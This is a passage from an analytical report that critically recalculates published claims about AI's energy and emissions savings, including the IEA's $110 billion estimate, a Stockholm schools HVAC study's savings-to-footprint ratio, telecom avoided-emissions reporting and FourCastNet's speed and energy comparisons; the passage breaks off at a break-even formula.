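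The school owner in Stockholm expected its system to pay for itself in less than three years when it chose the supplier in 2018. Paccou and Roussilhe report this projection but did not analyse the actual return. To meet it with savings of €0.7 million a year, the system would have to cost less than about €2.1 million for the schools in the study, including three years of fees. When the IEA asked energy companies what kept them from adopting AI, some named high costs or uncertain returns, though more named a lack of digital skills.

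### Shifting load to cheaper hours

Some AI systems lower electricity bills mainly by changing when a building or factory uses power. For instance, they may heat a building before prices rise and let it cool during the expensive hours. Some of the heat leaks out before it is needed, so total consumption can go up.

In the following example, a building uses 10 MWh a day, and the AI moves 3 MWh from the evening to the night. Heat losses raise this to 3.3 MWh at night. The last two rows show the effect on emissions on two different grids. On both, a gas plant that emits 400 kg per MWh responds to demand in the evening. At night, the first grid has surplus wind power and a marginal factor of 50 kg per MWh. The second relies on a coal plant to respond to demand at night, which emits 900 kg per MWh.

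| | Evening | Night | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | €200 | €50 | |
| Use before (MWh) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Use after (MWh) | 3 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Bill before | €1,200 | €200 | €1,400 |
| Bill after | €600 | €365 | €965 |
| Change in emissions, wind at night (kg) | −1,200 | +165 | −1,035 |
| Change in emissions, coal at night (kg) | −1,200 | +2,970 | +1,770 |

The bill falls by 31 per cent and energy use rises by 3 per cent, while emissions fall by a tonne in one case and rise by almost two in the other. A single annual factor of 300 kg per MWh would show a rise of 90 kg in both cases, because it reflects only the extra 0.3 MWh. Some of the GHG Protocol's respondents similarly said that conventional emissions accounts can show batteries and demand response (cutting or moving consumption when the grid is under strain) only as an increase.

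Abitbol and colleagues found that sewage plants run by PureControl's software moved some aeration to off-peak hours. They report that emissions fell by nearly 10 per cent, the same as electricity use. A constant emission factor would produce this match, so the emissions figure probably doesn't reflect whether the electricity was cleaner during the new hours.

Claims about load shifting often come in units of power. The IEA reports that AI manages 1.5 million heating, ventilation and cooling devices in eight European countries and has "unlocked 2 GW of demand response". That is about 1.3 kW per device, and it measures how much demand the system can shift at one moment. This helps the grid when supply is tight, but it is not an energy saving. Converting it into tonnes of emissions requires knowing when the devices switched off and when they made up the postponed use.

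### The IEA's $110 billion a year

One of the most prominent cost figures comes from the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimates that power plants worldwide could save up to $110 billion a year until 2035 if they widely adopted existing AI applications. The total has three parts, which add up to slightly more than the headline:

| Part | Main assumption | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | 5% lower fixed costs, 10% lower variable costs | About $40 billion |
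| Fuel | 6–8% more electricity from the same coal and gas | About $40 billion |
| Deferred construction | Plants run four years longer | Up to $35 billion |

The first part is inconsistent with the IEA's own assumptions. The IEA assumes that 80 per cent of the costs are fixed and 20 per cent variable, with savings of 5 per cent on the fixed costs and 10 per cent on the variable ones. The overall saving is therefore 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 per cent, but the IEA calls it "up to 10%". If $40 billion is 10 per cent of the costs, 6 per cent is $24 billion and the three parts total about $99 billion.

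For fuel, the IEA assumes that better scheduling of operation and maintenance raises average efficiency by "3%". This fits the 6 to 8 per cent in the table only if it means three percentage points. A coal plant that turns 43 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity instead of 40 per cent produces 7.5 per cent more electricity from the same coal. That is a large gain to expect from scheduling, and the IEA cites no plant that has achieved it. The saving also depends on fuel prices, which the IEA does not state here. Its figures imply about $130 per tonne of coal equivalent and 15 cents per cubic metre of gas.

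The third part is investment that plant owners would postpone rather than avoid. Running plants for four more years would delay the retirement of 435 GW of capacity and defer $760 billion of investment, which the IEA converts into yearly payments on the capital. The 435 GW include 170 GW of coal plants. If these ran half the time and emitted 0.9 tonnes per MWh, they would emit about 670 Mt a year, not far below the 850 Mt that the IEA expects the fuel savings to prevent. How much of the 670 Mt would be additional depends on what would have replaced the coal plants. So a third of a cost figure that people may read as a climate benefit comes from a change that could raise emissions.

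None of the percentages was measured. The IEA says real case studies informed its scenario, but it does not link the 5 per cent, the 10 per cent or the four years to any of them. It ignores rebound, subtracts nothing for software, sensors or integration, and assumes that the industry overcomes many of today's barriers to adoption. At most, the starting points, such as existing capacity and fuel use, were measured.

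The IEA also gave fewer qualifications as it repeated the figure. *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*, an IEA summary of the chapter, attributes the $110 billion to "avoided fuels and lower costs" and leaves out the longer lives of coal plants. On its general web page about AI, the agency writes that the electricity sector could save this amount if it widely adopted existing applications, but does not list the three parts.

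### A vendor's estimate for power plants

Siemens Energy worked with NVIDIA on a digital twin (a computer model that mirrors a real machine) of a heat recovery steam generator, which uses a gas turbine's exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Hot water and steam corrode the generator's pipes, so operators regularly shut it down to check the thickness of the pipe walls. According to NVIDIA, Siemens Energy estimated that cutting the industry's average planned downtime of 5.5 days by 10 per cent would save $1.7 billion a year. insideHPC's *Siemens Energy Taps NVIDIA Omniverse for Power Plant Digital Twin* (2021) reported the same estimate.

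The 5.5 days may come from maintenance records. The 10 per cent is an assumption, not a result the digital twin achieved. Neither article explains how Siemens Energy valued the time. Ten per cent of 5.5 days is 13.2 hours. At a wholesale price of $50 per MWh, $1.7 billion buys 34 million MWh, and producing that much in 13.2 hours would take about 2,600 GW of plants running at full power. That is more than all the gas-fired plants in the world, so Siemens Energy must have assumed much higher prices or included other costs, such as inspection and repair.

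Lost sales would overstate the cost of an outage. An idle plant burns no gas, so its owner loses only the difference between the price of electricity and the cost of fuel. Other plants sell the missing electricity, so the industry as a whole loses less than the owner does. Operators also tend to schedule maintenance for seasons when demand and prices are low.

The estimate changed when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated it. Digital Engineering quotes him as saying that the industry could save nearly $2 billion a year by reducing downtime "by five to seven days". That is about ten times the reduction in the original estimate, for almost the same saving in dollars. At the original rate of $1.7 billion for 13.2 hours, five to seven days would be worth $15 billion to $22 billion. Huang may have mistaken the average downtime of 5.5 days for the reduction. He also said that accurate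 predictions of corrosion could cut inspections and unplanned downtime by 70 per cent, but the $1.7 billion estimate was for planned downtime.

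## Drawing the system boundary and computing the ratio

The savings-to-footprint ratio divides avoided emissions by the AI footprint. That footprint depends on the system boundary, which is the choice of which equipment, activities and effects to count. An AI heating controller needs servers, sensors and a network, and its constant adjustments may wear out other equipment in the building. A seller who counts only the servers can publish a far higher ratio than one who counts everything, even if both start from the same meter readings.

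The Stockholm schools study is a good example because Paccou and Roussilhe published the emissions of each item. Paccou directs sustainability research at Schneider Electric, which supplies the schools' building management system, and Roussilhe is an independent researcher. From their figures a reader can calculate the published ratio of just over 60, but can equally well get 8 or 244.

### The schools and the measured saving

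SISAB, a company owned by the city of Stockholm, runs more than 600 school and preschool buildings. In 2018 it chose control software from the Swedish firm Myrspoven. For each property, the software searches a large library of mathematical expressions for the equation that best predicts how the building behaves. It uses that equation to plan ahead, much like the predictive control in the building trials, and sends new temperature and airflow settings every 15 minutes. Before SISAB used the software, staff changed the settings about once a month. The software uses data from 9,901 temperature and CO2 sensors that SISAB already had.

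Paccou and Roussilhe compared 2019 with 2023 and skipped the years between, when the pandemic disrupted the use of the buildings. They adjusted the consumption figures for weather.

| | 2019 (MWh) | 2023 (MWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District heating | 76,586 | 74,198 | −3.12% |
| Electricity | 39,489 | 35,962 | −8.93% |
| Total | 116,075 | 110,160 | −5.1% |

The software runs in 120 properties, but the table covers 87. Paccou and Roussilhe left out the other 33 because the energy data were insufficient or other energy-saving projects made it hard to tell what the AI had contributed. Excluding a school that had just got new windows is sensible, but the researchers do not give the change in energy use at the excluded properties, so readers cannot check whether the selection raised the average.

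The study has no control group. Its "business as usual" baseline assumes that SISAB would have gone on using energy as it did in 2019. Yet SISAB already ran energy audits and adjusted settings remotely, and Paccou and Roussilhe write that they could not quantify what those measures would have saved. In an appendix they acknowledge that this baseline is not recommended in the ITU standard they followed and is incompatible with a second method, from the European Green Digital Coalition. The electricity figure also covers lighting, computers and kitchen appliances, so savings from more efficient lamps would be credited to the AI. Electricity prices in Europe jumped in 2022, which gave every school owner a reason to use less.

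Small background changes in energy use greatly affect the result. If heat and electricity use would each have fallen by 1 per cent a year without the AI, the electricity saving in 2023 would be 1,971 MWh instead of 3,527. The heat baseline would be 73,568 MWh, less than the schools actually used, so the AI would appear to have raised heat consumption by 630 MWh. Avoided emissions would drop from 259 tonnes to 54.

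But KTH, Stockholm's technical university, reports on a web page about SISAB's system that the average temperature rose by one degree while energy use fell. Warmer rooms need more heat, so the schools would have saved more at the old temperature. The page does not specify which schools or years it covers.

A control group might have settled much of this. The 87 properties use less than half of SISAB's 250 GWh a year, and any of its other schools without the AI could have been used to measure how energy use changed in Stockholm schools generally. The result is instead a before-and-after measurement by the seller and its partners, which is rank 4 in the table of evidence.

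### A yearly saving divided by four

At average emission factors, the fall in energy use amounts to 259.17 tonnes of emissions. Paccou and Roussilhe inconsistently treat this figure as the saving for 2023 in some places and as the total for the four years from 2019 to 2023 in others. Using the second reading, they divide it by four to get an "average yearly carbon saving" of 64.8 tonnes. They then divide that by the 1.06 tonnes that the AI's computing emits in a year to get their ratio of 61.

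The yearly reading is correct. A household that used 5,000 kWh in 2019 and 4,600 kWh in 2023 is using 400 kWh a year less, not 100. If the schools' saving had grown evenly as the software came into use, it would have been about 65 tonnes in 2020, 130 in 2021, 194 in 2022 and 259 in 2023. That adds up to 648 tonnes, an average of 162 a year. The 64.8 tonnes is therefore how much the annual saving grew each year, so it isn't useful for computing a ratio.

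The study's definitions support this. Its unit of comparison is one year of heating and ventilation, and the appendix lists the footprint per year. In his interview with Spaces4Learning, Paccou compared an annual saving for Boston with 250.6 tonnes for Stockholm, which makes sense only if the Stockholm figure is also annual. Schneider Electric has advertised both versions. Its Swedish download page gives more than 250 tonnes a year, while a press release on 3BL Media, *Schneider Electric’s New Researches Forecast AI’s Impact on Energy Consumption*, gives 65 tonnes a year, "roughly 60 times the actual embodied carbon footprint" of the AI system. "Embodied" normally refers only to manufacture, but the 1.06 tonnes also includes the electricity the servers use.

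The table combines both readings of the saving with three boundaries for the footprint.

| What the footprint includes | Footprint (tCO2e a year) | Ratio with 259.17 t | Ratio with 64.8 t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 1.06 | 244 | 61 |
| Computing, sensors and networks | 1.22 | 213 | 53 |
| All of these and early replacement of controllers | 8.51 | 30 | 8 |

The best-supported ratio in the table is 30, which uses the annual saving and counts every added emission that Paccou and Roussilhe could quantify. Their published ratio of 61 contains two errors that partly cancel. Dividing the saving by four lowers the ratio fourfold, and counting only the emissions from computing raises it eightfold.

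The ratio of 30 still depends on accepting the business-as-usual baseline. With the background fall of 1 per cent a year, it would be about 6. If each kilowatt-hour of electricity saved in Stockholm avoided 200 g of CO2 on the wider grid, as in the earlier example with marginal factors, the ratio would be about 96. The AI needs to have caused only 3.3 per cent of the measured fall in emissions to offset its footprint, so it very probably avoided more emissions than it caused.

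### Controllers that wear out early

Most of the footprint comes from small controllers, made by other companies, in the schools' plant rooms. Each controller stores every new setting in a memory chip that can take about 100,000 writes. The memory would outlast the building if settings changed monthly, but they change every 15 minutes on 253 working days a year, which adds up to 24,288 writes a year. At that rate the memory fails and the controller lasts just over four years instead of ten.

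Paccou and Roussilhe put the life-cycle emissions of one controller at 67.83 kg, and the schools have 753 of them. Spread over ten years, the total is 5.1 tonnes a year. Shortening the controllers' lifetime by a factor of 2.43 raises this to 12.4 tonnes, so the AI adds 7.3 tonnes a year, almost seven times the emissions from its computing.

The 7.3 tonnes is calculated from the memory's specification, not from a count of failed controllers, and could be too high or too low. If the AI also changes settings at weekends and in the holidays, the extra emissions are 12.79 tonnes. If it makes half as many changes as assumed, they are 1.10 tonnes. The study's appendix gives the 12.79 figure, but its main text gives 7.3 tonnes for this extreme case too, apparently copied from the average case. Replacing a controller early adds only the emissions from making and scrapping it, but the 67.83 kg also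 includes the electricity it uses over ten years, so 7.3 tonnes is probably somewhat too high.

Paccou and Roussilhe did not count wear on actuators, the motors that move valves and dampers. Schneider Electric's *How AI and ML can reduce energy demand* (2022), an earlier article on the same schools, advised customers to avoid large and frequent changes of settings because they wear out actuators.

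There is also a choice about where in the fraction to put the controllers. Paccou and Roussilhe class their early replacement as an indirect effect of the AI, along with the energy saving. One could therefore subtract it from the saving instead of adding it to the footprint:

(259.17 − 7.30) ÷ 1.22 = 207

259.17 ÷ (1.22 + 7.30) = 30

Both calculations cover the same schools and give the same net saving of about 251 tonnes, yet one ratio is seven times the other. Putting all added emissions in the denominator is better, because readers take the AI's footprint to mean all the emissions it causes. Otherwise, a seller could subtract inconvenient emissions from the savings in the numerator, where they barely change the ratio.

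### Servers and their electricity

The software runs on two rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. One retrains the model of each property every day, which takes 230 seconds each time, and accounts for 0.43 tonnes of emissions a year. The other calculates the new settings and accounts for 0.63 tonnes. Both figures include the manufacture of the servers. Paccou and Roussilhe did not know exactly where the servers were, so they used the average European emission factor, which works against Schneider Electric because it is much higher than the Swedish one.

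Another choice favours the company. The machine that calculates the settings contains a graphics processor (GPU), which speeds up AI calculations, but the researchers lacked data on it and modelled it as an ordinary processor (CPU). They warn that the resulting footprint is probably too low. The GPU is a Tesla T4, which draws at most about 70 watts. Running at full power all year on electricity that emits 300 g per kWh, it would add about 0.2 tonnes, plus the emissions from making it. That would lower the ratio from 244 to about 205 if computing were the whole footprint, but would hardly change the ratio of 30.

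The number of calculations is a larger problem. The study describes a calculation every 15 minutes for each of 100 properties, which makes 9,600 a day, but gives the total as 1,920. If 9,600 is right and emissions rise in proportion, calculating the settings produces 3.1 tonnes a year instead of 0.63. The study also counts emissions from the daily retraining but not from developing the software.

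The saving and the footprint cover different sets of schools. The saving comes from 87 properties, but the footprint includes 753 controllers, which at about six per property belong to roughly 120 properties, and computing that serves 100. Scaling both the controllers and the computing down to 87 properties cuts the footprint to 6.3 tonnes.

The next table shows what each of these changes does by itself to the ratio and to the net saving (avoided emissions minus footprint).

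| Change | Footprint (tCO2e a year) | Ratio | Net saving (tCO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 30 | 251 |
| Controllers, fewest changes of settings | 2.3 | 112 | 257 |
| Footprint scaled to 87 properties | 6.3 | 41 | 253 |
| All sensor emissions charged to the AI | 9.8 | 27 | 249 |
| A hundred times more data traffic | 9.9 | 26 | 249 |
| 9,600 calculations a day | 11.0 | 23 | 248 |
| Controllers, most changes of settings | 14.0 | 19 | 245 |

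Depending on the boundary, the ratio varies by a factor of six, but the net saving varies by only 5 per cent. When the footprint is small, most of the effort in a boundary dispute therefore goes into a number that hardly affects the climate. It makes more sense to check the baseline first, because it can remove four-fifths of the saving.

Paccou and Roussilhe also left out some effects that they had identified. The AI raised the load on the schools' automation servers by 5 to 10 per cent. They had no precise data on this increase but expected its emissions to be very small. They did not count what SISAB did with the money it saved either.

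### Sharing the sensors

The sensors pose a common problem, because they serve several purposes. SISAB had installed them before it bought the AI, and it uses them for other things as well. Deciding how much of their footprint belongs to the AI is called allocation:

allocated footprint = footprint of the equipment × share assigned to the AI

Making and scrapping the 9,901 sensors and the receivers that collect their data causes 1.40 tonnes of emissions a year, averaged over a 15-year life. Paccou and Roussilhe considered two ways to set the share and then chose a third.

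If we count only what changed because of the AI, its share of the sensors' footprint is zero, since the sensors would be there anyway. If the footprint should be split among everyone who benefits, the share could be proportional to use. The AI had used the sensors for about five of their 15 years, which suggests 33 per cent. But other systems use the same data, so the researchers settled on 10 per cent, or 0.14 tonnes, with no calculation to support that figure. They call it "conservative", which is odd, because a conservative estimate would err towards a larger footprint.

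To test their choice, Paccou and Roussilhe assigned the full amount to the AI and found that it made little difference. They report an increase from 0.06 to 0.63 tonnes, but their own table implies an increase from 0.14 to 1.40. Their conclusion holds if the footprint includes the controllers, because the ratio only falls from 30 to 27. Without the controllers, it falls from 213 to 105, so a company's published ratio of 213 would depend heavily on an arbitrary percentage.

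SISAB should use a share of zero when deciding whether to buy the software, while a school owner who has to buy sensors for the AI to work should use 100 per cent. This is one reason a ratio measured at a well-equipped customer does not carry over to the next one. The same reasoning applies to the network. Paccou and Roussilhe counted 0.014 tonnes for sending 123 GB a year, although the cables and routers would probably have used almost the same electricity without that traffic.

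### Minerals and energy

A carbon ratio covers only one kind of environmental damage. Paccou and Roussilhe also estimated the use of scarce minerals in kilograms of antimony equivalent, a unit that weights each metal by its scarcity. The AI system and its side effects add 0.14 kg a year, about four-fifths of it from replacing controllers early. The researchers call this a net increase, but they had no mineral data for the heat and electricity that the schools saved. Producing less energy wears out fewer turbines and pipes, so the true net figure is unknown. The study does show that a product can save carbon while using up more electronics.

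The ratio also depends on whether it compares energy or emissions. By the study's figures, the schools saved 5,915 MWh, while the AI system and the extra controllers account for about 44 MWh, which gives an energy ratio of 135, compared with 30 for emissions. The two energy figures are not quite comparable, because the 44 MWh measures fossil resources and the 5,915 MWh is metered heat and electricity. But most of the gap between the ratios arises because Stockholm's heat and power are unusually clean, so each megawatt-hour saved there avoids little CO2, while the electronics are made in factories that use dirtier energy. For the same reason, applying the saving to Boston, as Paccou and Roussilhe do, would raise the carbon ratio to about 208 with no change in the software.

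### Schneider Electric's other ratios

Schneider Electric's *Using AI to optimize HVAC systems in buildings* (2022), published two years before the study, gave better percentages for the same owner. It reported that the software cut heating energy by 4 per cent, electricity by 15 per cent and emissions by 205 tonnes after about five winter months in 624 school buildings. The company calculated these savings by comparing energy bills from two winters. The later study used full years and adjusted for weather, and found an electricity saving of 9 per cent. The number of buildings does not match the study either. Paccou and Roussilhe describe a system that runs in 120 properties, and although a property can contain several buildings, SISAB has only about 600 buildings in all.

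The earlier article also has the system paying for itself in two years, a claim that the later study did not test.

The ratio grew after the study came out. In *Is AI over-hyped or transformational?*, Frédéric Godemel, who heads Schneider Electric's energy management business, gives it as 1:200 and says that a tonne of CO2 spent on building and running the AI avoids about 200 tonnes in the schools. He does not show the calculation, but both 213 (the annual saving divided by the emissions from computing, sensors and networks) and 207 (the same with the controllers subtracted from the saving) would round to 200. If he used either figure, he corrected the division by four but still left the controllers out of the footprint. He also describes the research as a study of "600 educational buildings", which is SISAB's whole stock, while the saving comes from 87 properties.

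Rambach, the company's AI chief, gets his 1:600 ratio by comparing two tonnes saved per building with three kilograms emitted by the AI. In Stockholm, the computing alone emitted about 11 kg per property, and the whole footprint was about 73 kg. Dividing Rambach's two tonnes by those footprints gives ratios of about 190 and 27. His system may emit less, but he counts only the emissions from "running the model", so his general ratio leaves out the manufacture of any equipment.

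His highest ratios, 1:3000 to 1:5000 for a university microgrid, and the matching savings of 300 to 500 tonnes a year imply the same AI footprint of 0.1 tonnes, so the range reflects only uncertainty about the saving. Godemel gives an average saving of 109 tonnes per site across 97 microgrids, and with the same footprint the average ratio would be about 1:1100. Neither executive explains the baseline. A microgrid usually includes solar panels and batteries, which would lower emissions even if a simple timer controlled them. Only the extra saving from better timing should be credited to the AI, so the ratio depends on the size of that extra saving.

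The ratio of 30 from the Stockholm data is the only one of these that a reader can recalculate item by item. It is also one of the lowest, and I expect the others would shrink if the company published the same detail for them.

### From one product to a whole company

Schneider Electric also makes a claim for everything it sells. In a sponsored article in a Norwegian technical magazine, Schneider Electric (2026) reported that its products had helped customers save or avoid 862 Mt of CO2, above its target of 800 Mt. The article lists no products or baselines. It gives no emissions for the company, so a reader cannot calculate an enablement factor from the total.

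The telecoms operators best show what can go wrong in such totals. Bieser and colleagues reviewed ten years of sustainability reports from the ten largest operators by revenue. Five of the ten published avoided emissions, and the researchers added three more companies that they knew did so. They traced the wide differences between the operators' factors to a few recurring faults.

The most serious fault, already mentioned, is that operators count only services expected to lower emissions. Even among those, the choice is inconsistent. BT counts online shopping on the grounds that it would be impossible without broadband. That reasoning applies to every other operator, but only three of the seven that list their services include online shopping. A similar problem arises with Schneider Electric. Godemel mentions that the company is developing data-centre designs with NVIDIA for racks that draw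 up to a megawatt each. A full account of its effect on emissions would have to include any data centres these designs help to expand, as well as the schools.

Operators also add services to their lists over time. Vodafone's list grew from 10 to 28, and its factor rose from 4.4 to 25.7 between 2021 and 2023. The company attributes the rise mainly to smart logistics and fleet management. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an operator launched a new service or began counting an old one, so a factor may rise because the list got longer, without any additional saving.

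Operators also draw different boundaries around their own footprint. In corporate emissions reports, Scope 1 covers the company's own sources (such as its vans), Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers its suppliers and the use of its products. Some operators leave Scope 3 out of the ratio. If an operator with 8 Mt of avoided emissions has 1 Mt in Scopes 1 and 2 and 3 Mt in Scope 3, its factor is 8 without Scope 3 and 2 with it. Bieser and colleagues expected operators that omit Scope 3 to report much higher factors, but in many years the two groups' factors were similar. Differences in how operators estimate savings are evidently large enough to hide the effect of omitting Scope 3.

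Double counting arises when savings from several services that reduce the same emissions are added together. Vodafone claims savings from electric vehicles, video conferences, navigation and smart parking, all of which cut emissions from road traffic. Suppose that a commuter's car emits 2,000 kg a year. Working from home two days in five saves 800 kg, better routes save 10 per cent, or 200 kg, and an electric car saves 70 per cent, or 1,400 kg. Added together, the savings come to 2,400 kg, more than the car emits in a year. Applied one after another, the measures save 1,676 kg, because each reduces only the emissions that remain. Of the eight operators, only AT&T states that it removes such overlaps systematically.

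Several companies can also claim the same saving, as with Google's solar panels. Schneider Electric and Myrspoven could each claim all 259 tonnes saved at the Stockholm schools, and SISAB's own emissions report would show the reduction too.

Bieser and colleagues also see a problem with the incentives. If a company's published factor falls, the company looks as if it is making less effort, and the method gives it enough freedom to avoid reporting a fall. Seven of the eight operators set a target factor, and five of them report reaching it. Several hire consultants to do the calculation, but the consultants depend on the operators for their fees.

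### What the review recommends

Bieser and colleagues make eight recommendations, which apply equally well to a company that sells AI:

1. Analyse all services systematically, including those that raise emissions.
2. Count a service only if the company contributes substantially to it.
3. Describe the baseline as openly as the saving, and prefer a projection to a fixed year.
4. When claiming the whole saving from a shared service, explain what the company contributed and who else was necessary.
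5. Remove overlaps between services, and do not add up totals from different companies.
6. Include direct and indirect rebound effects in the calculation, or at least describe them.
7. Test how far the result depends on extrapolating from a few cases, and write of "potentials" unless the company has measured the effect.
8. Consider commissioning an independent review.

The fourth recommendation is a compromise: the researchers found no fair way to divide a saving among companies, so they accept that each may claim all of it. This makes the fifth recommendation, which bans adding up the totals, essential, but investors and governments who compare companies or sectors are likely to add them anyway. The second recommendation leaves a lot to judgement, because Bieser and colleagues say that the meaning of "substantial" depends on the service. A company could count its role in electric cars as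 substantial but not its role in fast fashion.

They advise against subtracting potential savings from a company's real footprint to get a net effect, because the footprint has already occurred and the savings may never happen. For measured savings, however, the ITU standard recommends subtracting the footprint of the services concerned from the avoided emissions. Paccou and Roussilhe did this and published the net figure, 250.65 tonnes, alongside their ratio.

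Jan Bieser, the review's lead author, praised the Stockholm study in its foreword as an excellent example of such an assessment. The study meets several of his recommendations, since it measures real consumption, looks for harmful side effects and tests its assumptions. But the foreword is not a critical review, and Paccou and Roussilhe state that the study had none. A reviewer who recalculated the ratio would have noticed that an annual saving had been divided by four.

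## From faster computation to lower energy use

The Stockholm schools have heat and electricity meters, so their owner can see whether consumption fell. Claims about computing usually start from a speed-up instead, for example that an AI model produces a weather forecast thousands of times faster than the program it might replace. A speed-up lowers electricity use only if several other conditions hold:

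1. The AI model is as accurate as the old program.
2. It produces the same output in the same detail.
3. It uses less energy per run, not just less time.
4. It runs often enough to repay the energy spent on training.
5. The owner stops running the old program, or runs it less.
6. The owner does not fill the spare capacity with new work.

Most of these conditions fit into one equation:

energy saved in a year = (N − K) × E_old − M × E_new − T

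N is the number of times the old program ran each year before the AI was introduced, and K is the number of times it still runs. M is the number of AI runs, T is the energy used for training, and E_old and E_new are the energy per run of the old program and the AI. A speed-up affects only E_new. If a forecasting centre keeps all its old runs, K equals N, the first term is zero and the AI can only increase electricity use.

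### What the FourCastNet figures compare

NVIDIA's claim that FourCastNet is 45,000 times faster than conventional weather models and uses 12,000 times less energy goes back to *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the model's developers. The paper compares the model with the Integrated Forecast System (IFS), the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A physical model calculates the weather from equations for air, heat and moisture, whereas FourCastNet learned patterns from decades of past weather. The comparison is for a 24-hour forecast with 100 ensemble members, which are runs from slightly different starting conditions that show how uncertain the forecast is.

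The researchers estimated the energy use of the IFS without running it. They took a published timing, in which 1,530 nodes (the individual computers in a supercomputer) needed 82 minutes for a 15-day forecast with 51 members, scaled it to their smaller task, and multiplied the resulting time by the rated power of the processors. For FourCastNet, they timed it on nodes with four NVIDIA A100 graphics processors (GPUs) each and assumed that each node draws one kilowatt.

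| | IFS | FourCastNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time (node-seconds) | 984,000 | 22 | about 45,000 |
| Assumed power per node (watts) | 270 | 1,000 | |
| Energy (kilojoules) | 271,000 | 22 | about 12,000 |

The energy ratio is smaller than the speed-up because the GPU node draws almost four times as much power. Nobody measured the power draw of either machine. An A100 can draw 400 watts, so four of them could use 1.6 kilowatts, which would lower the energy ratio to about 7,700. The IFS figure is also too low, because it leaves out memory, networks and cooling.

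The speed-up of 45,000 is per node, and the difference in total running time is much smaller. By the researchers' figures, 3,060 IFS nodes would finish the job in a little over five minutes, and two FourCastNet nodes would finish it in 11 seconds, which is 29 times faster.

The FourCastNet in the table is also hypothetical. The real model works on a grid of about 30 km, but the IFS runs used 18 km, so the researchers timed an 18 km version. That version was untrained, so its forecasts could not be tested. Using it made their claim more cautious, since the real model was 145,000 times faster than the IFS.

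Pathak and colleagues acknowledged that the IFS was generally more accurate than FourCastNet and produced about ten times as many variables. FourCastNet underestimated the most extreme rainfall by about 35 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the IFS. The researchers wrote that they did not want to "tout a single numerical factor advantage". NVIDIA nevertheless advertised the two ratios without these qualifications in an article about a newer version of the model.

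Some of the speed-up comes from the chips rather than the AI. The IFS timing used Intel processors several years older than the A100. In the same article, NVIDIA reports that GPUs make existing physical weather models up to 24 times faster, so a centre could get that gain without machine learning.

ECMWF has its own comparison for the AI models it uses. Clare (2026), in *Data-driven weather forecasting*, a set of ECMWF training slides, gives three figures for replacing a physical forecast with an AI forecast:

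- The forecast takes 0.3 of the centre's billing units for computer use instead of 180,000, or 600,000 times fewer.
- It uses about 1,000 times less energy.
- It takes about 3 minutes instead of 30, or ten times less time.

Quoting the 600,000 figure as an energy saving overstates the saving by a factor of 600. The ratio of 1,000 is a better planning figure than NVIDIA's 12,000 because it comes from the organisation that runs both kinds of model, though both are rounded estimates.

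The possible electricity savings are modest. By the figures Pathak and colleagues used, the 15-day IFS ensemble took about 565 kWh. Two such forecasts a day would use about 410 MWh a year, which is the most an AI model could save. The measured fall in energy use at the Stockholm schools was 14 times larger, although their savings-to-footprint ratio was only about 30.

Climate simulation's emissions are small by the same standard. In *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, a roadmap published in October, Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) report that running the latest international round of climate simulations emitted 1,692 tonnes of CO2 at the eight institutions with complete data. The world's data centres emit about 180 Mt a year, roughly 100,000 times as much.

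### Weak baselines in simulation research

Weather models are part of a broader effort to replace numerical solvers with machine learning. A solver is a program that approximates the solution of equations, such as those for the flow of air around a wing. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on fluid-related equations. They found 82 articles, of which 76 claimed to beat the solver. Of those 76, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline.

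They judged each comparison by two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster if the user accepts a larger error. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1 per cent, and one second on a coarse grid, with an error of 2 per cent. An AI model with an error of 2 per cent takes half a second. It is 200 times faster than the fine run but only twice as fast as the coarse one, and only the second comparison is fair, because the errors are equal.

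The second rule is to compare with a solver that is efficient for the particular problem. Some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than others, and choosing a good one takes expertise that machine-learning researchers may lack. For example, one article used a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger solvers as baselines. In nine, the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the one in the original article, and in seven of the ten it beat the AI model. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

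The largest claims tend to rely on the weakest comparisons. Fourteen of the 76 articles followed both rules. Among those that stated their main result as a speed-up, the largest was four to five times, while articles with weak baselines claimed speed-ups of up to a million times.

The two researchers made these judgements themselves, and another expert might classify some articles differently. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, so the 79 per cent share is unlikely to be far too high. They also found signs that failures go unpublished, since only four of the 82 articles reported that machine learning did worse.

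The criticism applies less to recent weather models. They learn from records that combine a physical model with observations, so they can become more accurate than the physical forecast, whereas an AI model that learns from a solver's output can at best reproduce that output. Colfescu and colleagues scored several systems on five-day forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The physical model IFS scored 0.878, Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather scored 0.886, and Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast scored 0.900. The AI models therefore meet the condition of equal accuracy, at least for that quantity.

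### Spreading the training over the forecasts

NVIDIA's energy ratio applies to FourCastNet "when trained", so it leaves out the energy used for training. Colfescu and colleagues estimated the training energy of three AI models from the published training times and the rated power of the chips. They had to estimate the energy per forecast the same way, because no operational weather system, physical or AI, publishes measurements of it. Their estimates leave out cooling and the rest of the computer, so the true figures are higher.

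Spreading the training energy over one year of four forecasts a day, or 1,460 forecasts, adds about 2 kWh to each GraphCast forecast, which itself uses about 0.001 kWh. For Pangu-Weather it adds about 42 kWh to a forecast that uses 0.0004 kWh. Training therefore accounts for more than 99 per cent of each model's energy use over the year. Pangu-Weather uses less energy than GraphCast to run a forecast, but far more over the year when training is included.

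The break-even point is the number of forecasts after which the AI model has saved as much energy as its training used:

break-even = T ÷ (E_old − E_new)

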